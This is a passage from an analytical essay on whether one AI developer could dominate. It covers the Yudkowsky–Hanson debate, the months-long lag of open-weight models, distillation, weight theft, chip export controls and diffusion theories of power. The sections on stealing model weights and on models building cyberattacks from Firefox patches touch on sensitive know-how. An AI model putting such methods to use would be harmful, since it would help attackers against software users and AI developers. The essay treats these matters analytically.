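The debate kept returning to what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the general design of a mind, and that architecture was mostly a matter of deep insights. In 2011 he estimated that about ten insights were still missing, of which perhaps only one or two were important. He therefore thought a small team could find the last of them and build "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed. His best evidence was that humans have science and chimpanzees do not, even though a human brain is only about four times as large and is built on much the same plan.

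Hanson thought that most of a mind's power lay in its content, the huge stock of particular knowledge, habits and methods that people have accumulated. He compared the mind to New York City, which is powerful because of how much it contains, not because of a clever street plan. On his account, humans overtook chimpanzees because language let them pass on what they learned, and a machine that started in a basement knowing nothing would be hopelessly far behind. He also argued that to outdo the world's nearly ten billion people combined, the machine would need to be about ten billion times as capable as one person. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists waste most of their thinking on false leads and silly ideas, and guessed that fixing this alone would speed up the thinking part of science a thousandfold. Hanson answered that spotting a flaw in human thinking does not tell you how to build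 a mind, just as seeing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not tell you how to build a car.

Whether improvements would spread depended partly on whether AIs could learn from one another. Yudkowsky argued that they mostly could not. AI projects in 2008 shared almost nothing of what their programs had learned, and their designs were too different for one program to use parts of another. Even two copies of the same program that each studied an apple would store what they learned in different internal formats. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out with many different designs and then settle on one, after which sharing becomes easy.

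Yudkowsky also warned that a global takeoff might be no safer for people, because AIs could trade improvements with each other but could not install them in a human brain. People would then be like a country that could not receive investment or adopt new technology.

### The debate at Jane Street

The two men debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that those who first brought about an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers and industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against it.

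After the debate, the number of people supporting the motion fell from 45 to 32 and the number opposing it fell from 40 to 33, so twenty fewer people took a side. Hanson noted that he had technically won, but that the result reflected little on him because people with contrarian views usually win such votes. He had also told the audience that he thought Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of happening and that he was glad somebody was working on it.

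### How later writers scored the two men

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, posted on LessWrong in 2023, is the most careful scoring of the debate. It takes predictions from the collected debate that later events could test, and assesses whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by each outcome.

| Disputed point | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
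| Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts | Hopeless | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| AI or emulated brains first? | AI | Emulations, by a little | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs pass on what they have learned? | With great difficulty | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's advances help others? | Rarely | Usually | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Better algorithms | More computing and content | Hanson |
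| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear |

The author concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. His most striking success was about AI designs, which differed from project to project in 2008. By 2023 nearly all the leading models were versions of the transformer, so an advance in one laboratory could be used almost anywhere. Yudkowsky had been most clearly wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a mind as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. That might still be possible in principle, but nobody has found out how, and the successes since 2012 have come from far larger machines.

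In the comments, readers disputed some of the verdicts. One pointed out that two language models cannot exchange what is inside them, and that a model can learn from another only by training on its outputs. Another wrote that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. These are fair objections to the third row, but they hardly affect the fourth, because methods can spread even if trained models cannot be merged. The second commenter gave Yudkowsky a clear win for expecting very general AI soon, and Hanson a clear win on the importance of computing power, huge investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world.

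"A little better" probably understates Hanson's lead on the question of a local takeoff. His three rows all bear on that question, while Yudkowsky's two, on Cyc and emulated brains, have almost nothing to do with it. But all of them concern the years before AI could do AI research. Yudkowsky's central prediction was about what happens after that, so events up to 2023 could not test it.

Yudkowsky has judged the debate differently. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying a single human game. He argued that this refuted Hanson because it showed that centuries of accumulated knowledge about Go were worthless. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools might do without such knowledge. Language models, which are much more general, learned from much of what people have written. Even DeepSeek's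 R1-Zero, which in January 2025 learned to reason by trial and error without worked human examples, started from a model trained on nearly 15 trillion fragments of text.

In September 2021, in a written exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He meant that reality can be more extreme than his own forecasts. The speed of progress is stronger evidence against Hanson's position than against Yudkowsky's. But the scaling also weakens Yudkowsky's case for local takeoff, because it took more chips and money than a project in a basement could have.

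### The leading projects in 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. Several other American and Chinese companies follow, with the best Chinese models some months behind. The order at the top changes often. When OpenAI released its newest flagship in November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Anthropic's.

The *AI Index Report 2025*, by Nestor Maslej and colleagues at Stanford, compared leading models using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users judge two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. In early 2025, the tenth-best model was rated 5.4 percent below the best, compared with 11.9 percent a year earlier. The gap between the top two had shrunk to 0.7 percent. However, users may not notice differences that matter a great deal in research, and companies have stronger unreleased models. A laboratory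 that kept its best AI for its own researchers could be further ahead than public rankings show.

Den Otter's club would lack the money and staff to compete today. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, estimated that the chips and energy for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about $40 million. It found that such costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, fast enough to pass a billion dollars by 2027. The final training run also accounts for less than half of a developer's spending on computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors.

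A much smaller team can come close. The Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 authors on the report for its V3 model of December 2024 and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and buying the chips. DeepSeek built on years of published work by others. It fits the third row of the first table, except that it also published its own results.

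All these companies depend on the same few suppliers. Most of them buy chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. TSMC uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and ASML gets parts from about 5,000 other firms. If suppliers are counted, the group that makes a leading model is well within Sandberg's range. The companies also own parts of each other, which is an item on Hanson's list. Google and Amazon have invested billions in Anthropic and also rent computers to it, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025.

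Hanson's other reason to expect a narrower gap between projects, that information leaks, has become less certain. Laboratories once published nearly everything, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor its training method, and other leading companies have become similarly secretive. Methods still leak through departing staff and the models themselves.

### Outgrowing the world

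A project could outpace the rest of the world combined in AI research without producing more goods than the rest of the world. It is easier to argue that one project could pull ahead in research than in the production of goods.

Suppose a laboratory has a fifth of the world's AI researchers and a fifth of the computers they use, and AI then multiplies its research labour by ten, roughly Cotra's estimate for Anthropic. If only labour counted and nobody else had such AI, the laboratory would do 2.5 times as much research as the rest of the world combined. If labour and computing matter equally, it would do only about 80 percent as much, and would need sixteen times its original labour to match the rest of the world. Its rivals also use AI, which increases the labour it would need, but they keep secrets from one another and so cannot combine their results, which reduces it. The laboratory's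 share of the world's chips may therefore matter more than how clever its first automated researchers are.

Producing more than the rest of the world is much harder. *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), which Tom Davidson wrote for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a country leading in AI might come to dominate the world economy through growth alone, without attacking anybody, if growth gets faster as an economy gets larger.

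The United States produces about 26 percent of the world's output. If its economy grew by 10 percent a year and the rest of the world's by 3 percent, it would produce more than all other countries combined in about 16 years. If it grew by 30 percent a year, this would take four and a half years. No large economy has ever grown by 30 percent in a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) concludes that such growth is plausible once AI can replace most human labour, but that nobody should be confident of it.

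These calculations assume that the rest of the world makes no technological progress, which is the weakest part of the argument. The other countries together start with almost three times America's output. If larger economies do grow faster, and those countries had the same AI and shared what they learned, they would outgrow America. A single country could outgrow the rest only by automating first and then keeping the technology, or the chips, from most of them for years. It would also have to manage without much of what it now buys from them, including chips from Taiwan.

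A company starts much further behind. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. World output is more than a thousand times as large. If the two companies tripled their revenue every year, they would need more than six years to catch up, and most of that revenue comes from customers who must be able to afford the product. Selling AI also makes those customers more productive, so the rest of the world's economy grows along with the company.

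To avoid this, a company would have to keep its best tools to itself, as Hanson imagined UberTool doing, until it could make everything more cheaply than anyone else. Meanwhile, it would lose the sales that pay for its chips. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have as many specialists as Sandberg's small nation, and they could design factories, mines and power stations. But the company would still have to pay its suppliers until somebody had built them.

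## How quickly do rivals copy a leading model?

A company that keeps its best tools to itself has an advantage only until someone else builds equally good ones. Sandberg's 1998 comment on Vinge centres on this point. He argued that the differences between groups will grow if technology builds on itself and advances faster than knowledge of it spreads, but that nobody gets far ahead if knowledge keeps up. He left open which was happening, because nobody had measured either speed. For AI, researchers now have rough figures for both.

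### Growth against spread

Sandberg started from the gap between rich and poor countries. Many poor countries were doing reasonably well but looked almost static next to the rich ones, which could afford more of the scientists and engineers who would speed up growth further. Researchers in poor countries often could not pay for the journals in their own field.

Sandberg countered this with several ways that knowledge spreads. One is trade, and whoever sells knowledge still has it afterwards. He also appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that two groups gain by specialising and trading even if one is better at everything. A leader might therefore want to teach its partners, since they would become better customers. Another way is publication. Scientists who have contributed nothing can still read the latest papers, and the contributors lose very little by this. People also learn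 by asking each other. Sandberg expected the internet to help with all of this, and pointed to the new servers where scientists posted papers before journals printed them.

His main worry was that groups with advanced knowledge might trade it mostly with each other, because other groups have little to offer in return. Knowledge would then spread quickly among the leaders and slowly to everyone else.

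Vinge replied that geography would matter less. He imagined something like a third world scattered through every country, perhaps "city block by city block", with severe social strains. He also considered the old advantage of latecomers, who can install the newest equipment while richer places keep what they have already paid for. He doubted that this would matter much over the next thirty years, because new technology would be so superior and so easy to install that everybody would have to adopt it. He came closest to discussing copying elsewhere in his reply, when he described two states racing to build military superintelligence and spying on each other "with better and better technology".

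Sandberg wrote that exponential growth leads to exponentially growing differences. This is true of absolute differences, but if the growth rate is constant and the follower lags by a fixed time, the leader's ability stays the same multiple of the follower's. For one group to become totally dominant, that multiple has to grow, which happens if the lag lengthens or the growth rate rises.

### Three months, or six, or nine

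The delay is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the day each major model's weights came out to the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high. The scores came from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index keeps the same scale over time.

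On 3 December 2026, the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It has grown by one day every day since, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. The measured lag is therefore much shorter just after a big open release than just before one.

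Trend lines through such numbers are unreliable. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended one and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December, the day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin, who works for an AI software company, was partly joking. When he repeated the exercise on 18 tests, the average lag was just under five months and had hardly changed over the period.

The lag also depends on which abilities are tested. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, gives figures for an index of general ability and for cybersecurity. For the cybersecurity work, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes similar tests on slightly older models.

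| Who measured | When | What | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

Even these figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. A developer can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and a company trying to prove it has caught up has more reason to do so.

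In May 2026, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this estimate with a model Moonshot released ten weeks later, which rivalled the best American models on important tests. But most of those tests did not measure cyber abilities. The later cybersecurity figures fit the lower end of Amodei's range.

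The open-weight lag shows how long an ability takes to spread from a few companies to anyone with enough chips. Who might dominate depends most on the gap between the leader and its closest rival, which none of these figures measures because the closest rivals also keep their weights private. The October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's general index, with Google's newest close behind.

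### From papers and gossip to distillation

Hanson argued in 2008 that competitors would usually benefit from one another's advances. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, examines how AI companies do this and how much it helps those with few chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

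Knowledge leaks when researchers publish, gossip or change jobs. Often the most useful thing rivals learn is simply that something works. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information. Several imitators of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, appeared within months, and some used several times less computing power.

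This kind of copying has limits. A company that learned a rival's whole method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy their rivals' methods. Richer laboratories also learn from smaller ones by reading their papers, and can hire their staff by offering higher pay. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Karpathy worried in 2018 that open research mostly helps whoever has the most computers, and that worry still looks sound.

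Distillation favours the followers more clearly. A developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheap because the strong model's makers have already paid for the trial and error that produced good answers. It also undermines Sandberg's distinction between trading and teaching, because customers can use the answers a company sells them to train a competing model.

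Copying a model's abilities takes a modest amount of data. Passing on the reasoning skills of DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling its models, which means training their own models on its models' outputs. According to Fast Company Middle East, someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its abilities.

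Analysts disagree about how much distillation helps. Ho roughly estimates that it lets a company reach a given level of performance with several times less computing, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation played at most a small part in Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, which came second or third on several rankings of all models. It attributes K3's success to Moonshot doing the ordinary work on data, algorithms and engineering well. Both could be right, since distillation helps most with narrow skills and smaller models, and K3 was a large model with broad skills.

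### What DeepSeek showed in 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 130 days after OpenAI first previewed o1. OpenAI had not published its method, and it hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek still found a method that worked. It gave a model mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check, rewarded correct answers, and repeated this until the model learned to work through problems in long chains of steps.

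Investors overreacted to DeepSeek's R1 by concluding that leading models no longer needed many expensive chips, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company until then. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing used for OpenAI's o1, but its figure for o1 is a guess. A company that repeats a result also usually spends less than the one that had to discover it was possible.

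OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that its training data came from the web, which was by then full of AI-written text. Even if OpenAI is right, distillation alone would not explain DeepSeek's R1, because R1's central technique lets a model learn from its own attempts. Other groups soon repeated that technique on a small scale.

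DeepSeek then trained smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's answers and released those models too. On AIME, an American school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion, small enough to run on a phone, scored 28.9 percent.

The episode supports Sandberg's forecast that prior research and competing groups would surround any breakthrough. It also shows that a lag can change abruptly. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index from Raschka's, puts DeepSeek almost ten months behind in December 2024 with its previous model, V3, and about four months behind a month later with R1.

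But DeepSeek did not keep closing the gap. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November, again about four months later, DeepSeek released an open model that reached that standard on the same problems. In its December report on the model V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, and attributed part of its own model's weakness to a shortage of computing power. Measurements from the following year don't show a clear widening, though a company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is.

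### Stealing the weights

Theft would shorten the lag more than any other method, because the thief would need no training run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a fast office connection could send in a little over two hours. To slow such transfers, Anthropic has since 2025 limited how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND described 38 ways an attacker could try to steal model weights.

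The well-documented cases are less dramatic. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them on an internet forum. In early 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets to benefit China, but his files concerned chips and data centres, not model weights.

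A stolen model also becomes outdated. The thief needs chips to run it and doesn't get the staff who know how to improve it. If the victim's models double in ability every three months, then three months after the theft the copy is half as good as the newest model. A state that wanted to keep up would have to steal models repeatedly or steal the methods for making them, which exist largely as staff knowledge and internal code.

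### Models that nobody outside can use

Every published lag is counted from the day a closed model came out. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the difference could be large. Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI's reasoning project had existed, under another name, in November 2023. Counted from then, R1 came 14 months later instead of four. Counting from 2023 overstates the lag, since OpenAI had early results then but no finished product, but it gives an idea of how much a public comparison can miss. DeepSeek also had unreleased work, which this count leaves out.

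Keeping a model's abilities secret also gives rivals less evidence that the same approach is worth trying, and customers cannot distill a model (train their own on its outputs) if they have no access to it. A laboratory that wanted to lengthen its lead could therefore keep its best model for internal use, if it could do without the revenue.

Anthropic took a middle course with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in the spring of 2026, by giving it only to trusted organisations that defend software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The arrangement closely resembles the club Sandberg worried about, in which advanced groups share with one another and leave out the rest, but Anthropic restricted access for safety rather than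 because the others had nothing to trade.

The club lasted about five months. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Among AI companies, nearly the opposite of what Sandberg feared has happened. The leaders tell each other little, while the companies just behind them publish for everybody, including the leaders.

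### Chips

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just as Chinese developers were losing access to the best hardware for building a rival.

Chinese companies got around the controls. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. Renting was legal, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, put China's remote use of foreign chips in 2026 at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

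A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is aimed at this. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Parekh reports that Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggling and distillation in the same month. It is too early to see any effect on models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely. A company that is two months behind when it releases a model will be eight months behind just before its next release if that comes six months later, and fourteen months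 behind if it comes a year later.

Without foreign chips, Chinese companies would depend mostly on Huawei. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs to estimate the capacity of one of its largest sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and calculated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers inside could use. They inferred from Huawei's chip sales which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000.

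SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so the constraint is chips.

Comparing the largest sites somewhat exaggerates the difference between the countries. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The future difference depends more on chipmakers. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

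The Chinese companies have so few chips that they should be further behind than they are. At the recent pace of growth in effective compute, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would be more than three doublings, or nearly a year, behind. The measured lag in general ability is about a third of that. The difference is probably due largely to copying and more efficient use of computing power, and partly to tests that overstate the followers' ability. Chinese developers may also use a larger share of their chips for training, since they have fewer customers to serve.

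### A lag in months and a gap in ability

A lag says how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. To turn it into a gap in ability, one needs to know how fast the leader has moved since:

gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using METR's measure of ability, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the AI completes successfully half the time. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, and the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If the best closed model could handle twelve-hour tasks, the best open one could handle tasks of about seven hours. For tasks shorter than that, a customer would hardly notice which model did the work.

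*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the usual backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In Mozilla's data, open models were improving faster, with a doubling every 3.9 months, so they would need only about three months to reach that level. If both trends held, the open models would draw level with the leader in about eleven months, but this kind of extrapolation failed on 3 December. And if the followers' speed depends on distillation and rented chips, the new restrictions could make the forward-looking gap much longer than the backward-looking one.

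Epoch AI's measurements show that the gap has barely changed. It was about 7 points on the general index in October 2025, similar to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. It averaged 8 points in the first months of 2026, similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In Sandberg's terms, knowledge of how to build these models has so far spread about as fast as the models have improved.

### When three months would matter

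For most purposes, a three-month lead brings in money but gives little other advantage. An army takes years to buy a new weapon and train people to use it, so having a slightly better model does not improve the army within three months.

Cybersecurity is different because software can act immediately on what a model finds. Organisations with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. An attacker with the same head start could have exploited those vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its limited release worked, but the number gives some idea of what one model can do in a few months.

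After a flaw is found, people must also install the fix. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to work out the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Once such a model is public, defenders who have not finished installing fixes lose the benefit of the earlier lead.

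A three-month lead would matter much more if AI research sped up. With a doubling every two weeks instead of every three months, that lead would amount to a factor of about ninety instead of two. Followers could copy as quickly as they do today and still fall far behind, unless faster research also helped them copy faster. Sandberg thought greater intelligence would speed up the spread of knowledge as well as its growth.

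Even a ninetyfold advantage would not last if the followers kept working. Sandberg thought that the owner of a dominant technology would have to detect every similar project and be far enough ahead to prevent it. Several laboratories in at least two countries are a few months behind the leader and rely partly on chips it does not control, so the leader would have about three months to find and stop them all.

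## Who gains more, the inventor or the widest user?

Even a laboratory that nobody could copy would need other people to use its inventions. More based his economic objection to Vinge on this need in September 1998. Some scholars now argue similarly that the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one that invents it. If they are right, a lead of a few months in making models may matter less than a lead of a few years in using them.

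### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

More doubted that superintelligence would come quickly, but argued that even a sudden arrival would change the world gradually. A superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. Unless advanced nanotechnology and robots came first, it would also need time to build anything. It would therefore mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations, and would speed up the economy only a little as it joined.

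He thought the pace of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. One or two would have little effect compared with billions of people with better tools. He thought superintelligence would most likely grow out of a closer integration of people and machines. In that case, it could spread quickly, but no single owner would be far ahead.

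More cited office computers as evidence. Businesses had used them for decades, he wrote, but productivity had begun to improve only in the last few years, as companies reorganised their work around them. Economists had puzzled over this delay since 1987, when Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995. Over the next decade, which had begun three years before More wrote, it grew by nearly 3 percent a year.

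Electric motors had taken even longer. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories saw large gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the building to suit the flow of work.

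Most of the things on More's list can be bought, and a superintelligence could presumably earn money. It could also work with only the quickest partners available. But money can't easily remove his objections about construction time and permission, since even a rich superintelligence would have to wait for concrete to set and for officials to give approval. These delays wouldn't stop it from gaining power, but they would give other people time to respond.

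### Mobile phones and "social shear"

In the same discussion, Sandberg also complained that many people who predicted a permanent technological upper class had ignored how technologies spread. The share of people who use a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, among enthusiasts and the rich, then steeply, and levels off once most people have the technology. A graph from *Forbes* suggested to him that the curves were getting steeper with each new technology. In the 1980s, Swedes had nicknamed the mobile phone *yuppie-nalle*, the yuppie's teddy bear, because almost nobody else owned one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one, and it no longer conferred status.

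Sandberg noted that whether latecomers catch up depends on how fast new technologies appear. If a technology takes ten years to spread and its successor arrives after twenty, latecomers have ten years of equality, but if the successor arrives after one year, they are always behind. He also expected access to information technology to matter less over time than the skill to use it. That forecast fits AI well, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, but few people have reorganized their work around one.

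Hal Finney and Hanson discussed the same limit on 7 September 1998. Finney thought the world's computers might soon multiply humanity's ability to solve problems, but that growth figures might not show it. New ideas would leave the laboratories "far faster than they can be incorporated into society as a whole". He foresaw a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back, and others trying to hold society together. He added that shear strain often ends in catastrophe.

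Hanson replied that the speed at which people could absorb changes had long limited growth, and that there had always been "lots more ideas than we can implement". If so, a machine that produces more ideas adds to something already plentiful. But some ideas make other ideas easier to absorb. Software, for example, lets companies improve a program overnight for hundreds of millions of people, which nobody could do with a factory motor. Hanson's answer also does not resolve Finney's worry, because a group that absorbs new ideas much faster than its neighbours could pull away from them even if the average pace hardly changed.

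### Ding's three industrial revolutions

In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise more through broad adoption of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in nearly every industry. He opposes the theory that a country rises by dominating a few new industries early and collecting the profits. Wellisz (2024) explains Ding's argument in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Ding tested the argument with historical case studies and statistical analysis, according to a summary from his university's Elliott School, also titled *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

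| Period | The usual story | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise, from the late 1700s | Britain dominated cotton textiles | Many ordinary mechanics spread iron machinery through British industry |
| America overtakes Britain, from the 1870s | New industries such as chemicals and electrical goods decided the race, though Germany did very well in them | American engineers spread machine tools and standardised parts across manufacturing |
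| Japan's challenge, from the 1960s to the 1990s | Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips and should have overtaken America | America trained more software engineers and used computers in more industries |

A general-purpose technology benefits the wider economy only after firms have changed their equipment, training and organisation, which takes decades. By then the inventor's early profits are small compared with the gains across the whole economy. Countries differ most in how many competent engineers they have who can adapt the technology to a shoe factory or a railway. Ding calls the schools, standards and professional bodies that produce these engineers a country's skill infrastructure, which a few brilliant inventors cannot replace.

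Three cases are few, and in all of them the country that came out ahead was also a major inventor. The theory also explains which country grows fastest, but a country can do that without ruling everyone else. The United States had the world's largest economy well before 1914 and still could not give orders to Britain or Germany.

Simple arithmetic shows when Ding should be right about AI. A country's gain in output is roughly

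gain = share of work done with AI × improvement in that work

Suppose the inventing country's newest model improves the work it is used for by 30 percent, and the country uses it in 10 percent of its work. Its total gain is 3 percent. A rival country has an older model that improves work by 24 percent, but uses it in 40 percent of its work and gains 9.6 percent. To match the rival without wider use, the inventor would need a model that improved work by 96 percent. When followers are only months behind, as they now are in AI, differences in use can easily outweigh differences in quality.

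But a country cannot use AI in more than 100 percent of its work, while AI's value per task has no such limit. In this example, the rival can never have more than ten times the inventor's share. If the inventor's AI became more than ten times as valuable per task as the rival's, the rival could not catch up by using AI more widely. The formula also treats all work alike, although AI research makes the next AI better. Ding's theory therefore fits a world in which models stay close in capability, but not the local takeoff that Yudkowsky expected.

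### Electricity, cars and stealth bombers

Scott Alexander, whose post on openness had reached OpenAI's founders in 2016, made a similar distinction in his Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Edison may have won the electricity race, he wrote, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, and Steve Jobs and Bill Gates from computers, without changing the balance of power. Alexander considered nuclear weapons different because a country either has them or does not. He compared AI to the stealth bomber instead, because a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI rather than none.

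His exception is a fast takeoff, in which a country six months behind might find overnight that its rival has fusion power and starships. He accused many people of inconsistency because they call AI an ordinary technology when somebody asks for safety measures, but a race that must be won when somebody asks for a delay. That complaint is fair, although an official could consistently think AI is ordinary in every way and still want to have it first in a war.

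The car fits Ding's conclusion well and Alexander's poorly. Benz built his car in Germany, but by 1929 about four-fifths of the world's motor vehicles were in the United States. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses, while American factories built over two million military trucks during the war. Germany's shortage of oil and smaller industrial base explain much of this contrast, so it reflects broad industrial strength more than cars. Still, the balance of power did shift toward the country that used cars most widely.

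### AI as normal technology

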